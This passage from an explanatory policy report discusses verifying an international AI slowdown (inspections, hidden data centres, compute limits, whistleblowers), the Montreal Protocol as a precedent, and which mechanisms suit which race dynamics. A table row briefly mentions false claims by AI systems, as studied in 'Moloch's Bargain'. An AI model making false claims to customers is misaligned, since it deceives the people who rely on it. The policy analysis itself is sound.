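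Human inspectors could start sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending auditors into whole laboratories, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keep logs of experiments. The workload looks manageable too. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency makes about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres that could house about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The larger obstacle is secrecy. Anthropic has withheld information even from evaluators it invited, and the United States and China would each be admitting inspectors who act for a military rival.

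### Hidden data centres and small experiments

Inspectors can monitor a data centre only if they know it exists. Whether a hidden one matters depends on its size and on the limit in the agreement. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the loosest would ban those above 10²⁷. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, hidden data centres could reach these limits in the following times:

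| Hidden chips | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

Satellites can find most data centres of 10,000 chips unless their owners hide them, but they would probably miss smaller ones. A developer could break a strict limit on computation within a year using a container of chips, so such a limit is very hard to enforce. A loose limit is easier to enforce, but it allows more powerful models, and better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same computation.

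Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner from public information. They expect about a million to remain untraced after more work, enough for many hidden sites. They also caution that the 10,000-chip figure for satellites comes from one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Research is even easier to hide than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the new techniques behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters. However, researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale.

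Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms therefore relies heavily on people. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work permanently inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These methods will become less effective if AI systems take over the research, because developers can easily copy those systems and will need fewer people who might talk.

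Legal powers to inspect help only if governments use them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An AI treaty would also need an agreed response to cheating, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave for later work. Governments could prepare before they are ready to sign a treaty. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks on AI with China to develop verification methods.

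### How the Montreal Protocol succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that countries can escape a trap without a world government. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A country that kept using CFCs saved money, while everyone shared the damage. The Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later revisions ended nearly all production worldwide. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

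The treaty was partly a conditional commitment. It took effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The first to ratify therefore did not risk acting alone.

Trade limits then penalized countries that stayed outside. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling to them. In the two-firm game, suppose a similar measure cuts a lone outsider's payoff from 12 to 9, less than the 10 it would earn by joining. If neither firm joins, nobody imposes the limits and each still earns 6, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

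Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Substitutes lowered the cost of phasing out CFCs for everyone. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell the replacements, which were more profitable if its competitors had to give up CFCs too.

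The underlying problem was also easier than the AI race. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States, the largest user of CFCs, would gain far more than it spent by cutting them, even if no other country did, because the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers. Cheats also could not hide completely. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than would be expected from official figures. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after the discovery.

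AI has some of these advantages but lacks others:

| What helped with CFCs | The equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| A few large producers | Present: a few companies make the most advanced chips |
| Trade limits on non-members | Possible: members could refuse to sell chips to non-members |
| Substitutes | Partial: existing models could meet many needs, but offer no substitute for being ahead |
| Aid to poorer countries | Missing: members could offer them access to AI or a share of its profits |
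| Gains from acting alone | Disputed: they depend on how dangerous each country thinks its own AI is |
| Evidence of cheating in the air | Missing: small data centres leave no comparable trace |

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but these controls give China no reason to slow its AI development. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by joining and cutting its CFCs, whereas China cannot get American chips by slowing down. If the United States offered to relax the controls in return for verified restraint, they could help bring about an agreement, though China would then have more computing power if it later cheated.

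### Which mechanism fits which trap

A mechanism can break a trap only if it reaches the actors in it. A pact among six frontier developers might delay more capable models but would not change the incentives of the millions of firms that can already buy AI to replace workers. A national tax could change those incentives at home, but would not ease the rivalry between the United States and China and might make each government more afraid of falling behind.

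| Case | Most suitable mechanism | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's fish farms | A fine of more than $299 a month, if inspectors catch every offender | Pollution from lakes under other governments |
| Critch's automated companies | Common rules on human oversight, with trade limits on countries that refuse them | Oversight by people who approve what they do not understand |
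| Gradual disempowerment | Early limits on replacing people in government, and taxes that share the gains | The lost bargaining power of people whose work nobody needs |
| Layoff model | A tax on automation that covers business use | Firms that move abroad |
| Race models | A verified agreement to pace or pause | Hidden research, and competitors who prefer to race |
| False claims in *Moloch's Bargain* | Liability and consumer protection law | Claims that customers cannot check |
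| Safety commitments | Legal minimum standards, with evaluators whom developers do not choose | Promises that go beyond the minimum |
| The 2026 slowdown | A law for American developers and an inspected agreement with China | Any country that stays outside |

Breaking some traps takes more than one mechanism at once. An American law that made every frontier developer wait 60 days before using a new model in research would remove the advantage one American company could gain over others by skipping the wait. It would also slow American companies compared with Chinese ones, so Congress might abandon it unless China slowed down too. An agreement with China would in turn need such laws in both countries, because governments can promise restraint only if they can make their own companies comply.

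People facing gradual disempowerment may have to secure taxes and rules before they lose their bargaining power. Countries could strengthen the ozone treaty several times because delay did not weaken their power to act.
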